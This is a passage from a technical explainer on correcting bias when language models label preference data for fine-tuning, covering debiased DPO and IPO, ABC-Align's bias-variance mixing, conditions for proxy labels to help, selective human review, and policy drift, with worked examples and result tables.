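Here $v$ measures how complex the policies are, $\nu$ is the rate at which the model and people disagree, and $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on the starting policy's probabilities and the weights.

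| Term | Source of error | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{v/N}$ | Chance variation in the model-labelled pairs | More model-made labels |
| $\sqrt{v\nu/n}$ | Chance variation in the measured correction | More double-labelled pairs, or a model that agrees with people more often |
| $\sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert\hat w-w\rVert$ | Wrong weights for responses from another source | Knowing the source, or having people label the same kind of responses |

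The formula suggests that 500 double-labelled pairs with 25% disagreement are equivalent to $500/0.25=2{,}000$ human labels. The earlier calculation gave no gain, because a human label on an evenly split question already has a variance of at most 0.25. The bound omits such constants, and $1/\epsilon$ is very large for long responses, so the bound describes how the error changes with more data but not how large it is.

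Debiased IPO, a second method from the same study, drops the Bradley–Terry formula. It directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to those of the starting policy, and corrects that estimate with the double-labelled pairs. Errors in the preference model and in the response probabilities affect the result mainly through their product. If both are off by 10%, the product is 1%, and if either is exactly right, the product is zero. The method takes more computation because the policy has to write new responses throughout training.

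### How well the correction worked

To test debiased DPO, Xia and colleagues took data sets with a trusted label for every pair and flipped 40% of the labels at random. They then restored the trusted label on 20% of the pairs, which became the double-labelled set. For the sentiment task, they trained a model with 125 million parameters to continue film reviews positively. For the other two tasks, writing summaries and chat replies, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A further test on chat replies used labels from a weak language model instead of randomly flipped ones.

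| Task | Uncorrected DPO | Debiased DPO | DPO with all trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 40% flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, 40% flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Chat replies, 40% flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Chat replies, weak model's labels | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

These are win rates, against the starting model for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks with flipped labels. The correction recovered most of the drop in win rate caused by bad labels. But despite the study's title, random flips are a poor test of biased feedback. If 70% of people prefer a response, flipping 40% of labels lowers its recorded share to 54%, so the same response still gets most of the labels. A systematic error would reverse the preference on some kinds of pair. If the rate of random flips is known, a developer can also recover the original share without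 double labelling: $(0.54-0.40)/(1-2\times0.40)=0.70$. *Robust DPO*, an earlier method, builds this kind of adjustment into the loss function.

The test with labels from a weak model, Qwen3-1.7B, is more realistic. Its labels agreed with the trusted ones on 62% of pairs, but the trusted labels also came from a language model, Qwen3-30B, which judged the results too. GPT-4o mini supplied the "human" labels for the film reviews, while the tests with flipped labels on summaries and chat replies used real human labels. In the tests of debiased IPO on summaries and chat, the "human" labels came from Qwen3-1.7B, the same model used as the unreliable labeller in the other experiment.

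The study also doesn't compare debiased DPO with a policy trained only on the 20% of pairs that have trusted labels. At 40% disagreement, the fully corrected estimate of a simple proportion has a variance of at least $0.4/n$, compared with $0.25/n$ for an estimate from the trusted labels alone. By that calculation, a developer might get a better policy by discarding the flipped labels. The double-labelled pairs also came from the same source as the rest, so the experiments didn't test the reweighting.

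*DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators. It reports that, with several kinds of synthetic annotator, the results match or exceed those from training on fully human-labelled data.

### Accepting some bias

Debiased DPO aims to remove the model's error completely, which makes the result noisy when there are few human labels. ABC-Align, introduced in September 2026, leaves part of the error in place to reduce the noise. At each training step it computes the gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's weights, from human labels and from model-made ones. It then combines them as

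$$g=a\,g_{\text{corrected}}+(1-a)\,g_{\text{model}}$$

At $a=1$ this is the full correction, and at $a=0$ the policy learns from model-made labels alone. The error that remains on average is $(1-a)B$, where $B$ is the systematic error in the model's gradient. If $V$ is the variance of the best unbiased correction, the ideal weight with unlimited model-made labels is

$$a=\frac{B^2}{B^2+V}$$

The earlier example about lists shows when this is worthwhile. The model is off by 7 points and disagrees with people on 25% of pairs. With 50 human labels, the best unbiased correction has a standard error of 6.1 points, so $a=49/(49+37.5)\approx0.57$.

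| Typical error of the estimate | 50 human labels | 500 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model-made labels alone | 7.0 points | 7.0 points |
| Human labels alone | 7.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Best unbiased correction | 6.1 points | 1.9 points |
| Best mixture | 4.6 points | 1.9 points |

The mixture helps a lot with 50 human labels and hardly at all with 500. It would help more at 500 if the model's systematic error were only a point or two.

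These figures assume the developer knows the size of the systematic error. With 50 double-labelled pairs, the estimate of that 7-point error has a standard error of 7 points, so the developer can hardly distinguish it from zero. ABC-Align adjusts its weights during training, using estimates from each batch of data. Frankel and colleagues prove that over many steps this does nearly as well as the best fixed weights, but the proof assumes new human labels at every step, and a developer with a small set would have to reuse the same ones.

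In experiments with reward models, ABC-Align beat every alternative tested. When 1% of pairs had trusted labels and 20% of the other labels were flipped, it predicted 77% of held-out preferences, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for the trusted labels alone. In DPO, it reached 72% with trusted labels on 5% of pairs, while training on trusted labels alone reached 68% with six times as many trusted labels. However, the trusted labels in the DPO experiments weren't human, because the data came from UltraFeedback, whose preferences are based on GPT-4's ratings.

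Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that random flips don't represent systematic bias, and they also used four real reward models as labellers:

| Labeller's agreement with trusted labels | Trusted labels alone | All labels pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

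The labeller in the last row was an untrained model whose choices agreed with the trusted labels no more often than chance, yet adding its labels raised accuracy by 5 points. The reward model can't have learned what people prefer from these labels, but they may have kept it from fitting its few trusted labels too closely. Some of the gain in the other rows may have the same cause. ABC-Align also did better with the labeller at 74% than with the one at 82%, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

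### When a proxy helps at all

These corrections treat the model's error as something to subtract. A developer could instead learn as much as possible from the proxy data and then use human data to learn how the two differ. Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, give four conditions that guarantee a benefit from this approach. They compare the policy that best fits the true preferences with the one that best fits the proxy preferences:

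1. Both policies group prompts in the same way. If one responds identically to two prompts, so does the other.
2. Every way of responding that the true policy uses is one that the proxy policy also uses, though perhaps for a different prompt.
3. A fairly short list of numbers can describe all these ways of responding.
4. When the proxy policy responds similarly to two prompts, the true policy does too.

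Zhu and colleagues illustrate the conditions with an experienced doctor and a student doctor. The student recognizes that two patients with morning headaches have the same problem and knows all the standard treatments, but wrongly thinks the cause is stress. A few of the experienced doctor's prescriptions are enough to correct this mistake for every similar patient. A crowdworker with no medical training might not recognize which patients have the same problem, so there would be no simple correction to learn.

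Human labels can correct a labelling model that distinguishes wool from cotton but recommends water that is too hot for wool. If the model treats wool and cotton questions as the same, any correction that depends only on how the model groups them will change the labels for both. The developer would then need to learn the distinction from human data.

The developer first trains a policy on the proxy data, then freezes it and inserts a small adapter that learns from the human data. The adapter works with the short list of numbers in the third condition instead of the full representation of a prompt, so the theory requires much less human data. In the paper's bounds, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of human labels required by roughly $4\times2^D$, where $D$ is the length of the list. This factor is 128 for $D=5$ and about four million for $D=20$.

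The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so proxy data may help even when they fail. They are strict, since real language models rarely respond to two different prompts in exactly the same way. The 2024 version of the paper reports no experiments, and its comparison assumes that the first stage has learned everything it can from the proxy data. Even with infinite proxy data, the developer needs some data on the true preferences.

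### Sending difficult pairs to people

The methods described so far use human labels on a random sample. A developer can also have people label the pairs that the model is most likely to get wrong and keep the model's labels for the rest. Frankel and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Miranda and colleagues that divides pairs between people and a model to get the most from a fixed budget for human labeling.

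*RLTHF* (2025) uses a reward model to choose which labels people check. A language model first labels all the response pairs, and the developer trains the reward model on those labels. If the reward model scores the chosen response far above the rejected one, the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. If the difference is small or negative, the pair is either hard or mislabelled. People correct some of these pairs, and the developer retrains the reward model and repeats the process. The aim is to match the results of training on human labels alone, with far less human work.

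This finds labels that don't fit the pattern, so it can miss systematic errors, which are part of the pattern. If the language model always prefers lists, a pair in which a bad list won will have a large score difference, and its label will look like one of the most reliable in the set. *RLTHF* partly guards against this by having people check a sample of the pairs with the largest differences. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 checks for 100,000 pairs. That is enough to reveal a labelling model that is wrong about most of the pairs with large differences, but it could easily miss a mistake that affects 1% of pairs.

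*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sends cases where the reward model is uncertain to a stronger language model instead of to people. This is cheaper than human review and may help with unfamiliar responses, but it adds no human judgments and can't correct an error that both models make.

Choosing difficult pairs can also bias the statistical correction. Suppose the model overstates the preference for lists by 25 points on the hardest fifth of pairs and by 2.5 points on the rest, which averages to 7 points. If people label only the hard pairs, the developer will subtract 25 points from the model's estimate of 62% and conclude that 37% of people prefer lists. The developer can fix this by also labeling some easy pairs and weighting each group's error by its share of the data, which gives $0.2\times25+0.8\times2.5=7$ points. This becomes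 harder when earlier results determine which pairs people see next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most existing corrections for AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on the preferences collected so far.

### Whether human labels are the right target

All these methods move the model's labels toward the human ones, whether or not the human ones are better. Suppose the labelling model rejects 80% of laundry advice that would shrink a wool jumper, while hurried human raters reject only 40% of it. The correction treats the 40-point difference as the model's error and removes it, so it does more damage the better the model is at judging such advice.

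Zhu and colleagues also count ordinary human ratings as a proxy, because raters favor long answers. Dorner and colleagues point out that their results also apply to poorly instructed crowdworkers. A developer could therefore treat crowdworkers' labels as the cheap, biased source and correct them with a few expert judgments.

Experts' time is best spent on the pairs where the model and the raters disagree. If the model and the raters both labelled 500 pairs and disagreed on 25% of them, experts would need to judge only 125. If the experts mostly agreed with the raters, the model's labels would be worth correcting. If they mostly agreed with the model's labels, the developer would do better to keep those labels or write clearer instructions for the raters. This check would miss mistakes that the model and the raters share, because experts would not review the pairs where the two agree.

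A small sample also provides little evidence about uncommon mistakes. If bad advice about wool affects one pair in 500, the developer can expect one example in the double-labelled set, and a single rater's choice will determine how that mistake is corrected.

### Whether the sample still represents the policy

The developer measures the labelling model's error on responses from before training, but training then changes the policy. In the list example, the correction subtracts 7 points. If the trained policy writes longer lists, and the labelling model overrates those by 12 points, an error of 5 points remains. Having people label more of the original pairs would measure the 7-point error more precisely but would not reveal the other 5 points. This is likely to matter, because Dai and colleagues' reward model was much less accurate on unfamiliar responses.

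Reweighting can follow the policy for a short distance. Debiased DPO's weights only match the human-labelled responses to the model-labelled ones, so they don't change during training. Debiased IPO updates its weights to match the current policy, but as the policy moves, fewer and fewer of the old responses resemble what it now writes. Suppose the policy's answers have become longer by 2 standard deviations, as in the earlier example of a small length bias with $\tau=0.1$. Reweighting 500 old responses to match the new lengths leaves about as much information as

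$$\frac{500}{e^{2^2}}\approx 9$$

unweighted ones. For a shift of 1 standard deviation, the figure is about 184. If the policy has started to do something that no earlier response did, such as apologizing in every answer, no set of weights can help.

The developer can instead collect new double-labelled pairs as training proceeds. Frankel and colleagues do something similar when they apply ABC-Align to reinforcement learning on school mathematics, where a trusted automatic checker and a noisy reward model both score some of the policy's new answers at every step. If people replaced the checker, the developer would need new human ratings at each step, or would have to pause occasionally to have people label a sample. A developer who can collect 500 human judgments could use 100 for the starting policy and 100 for each of four later versions. Each correction would be less precise, but the developer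 would have a chance to notice a growing error.
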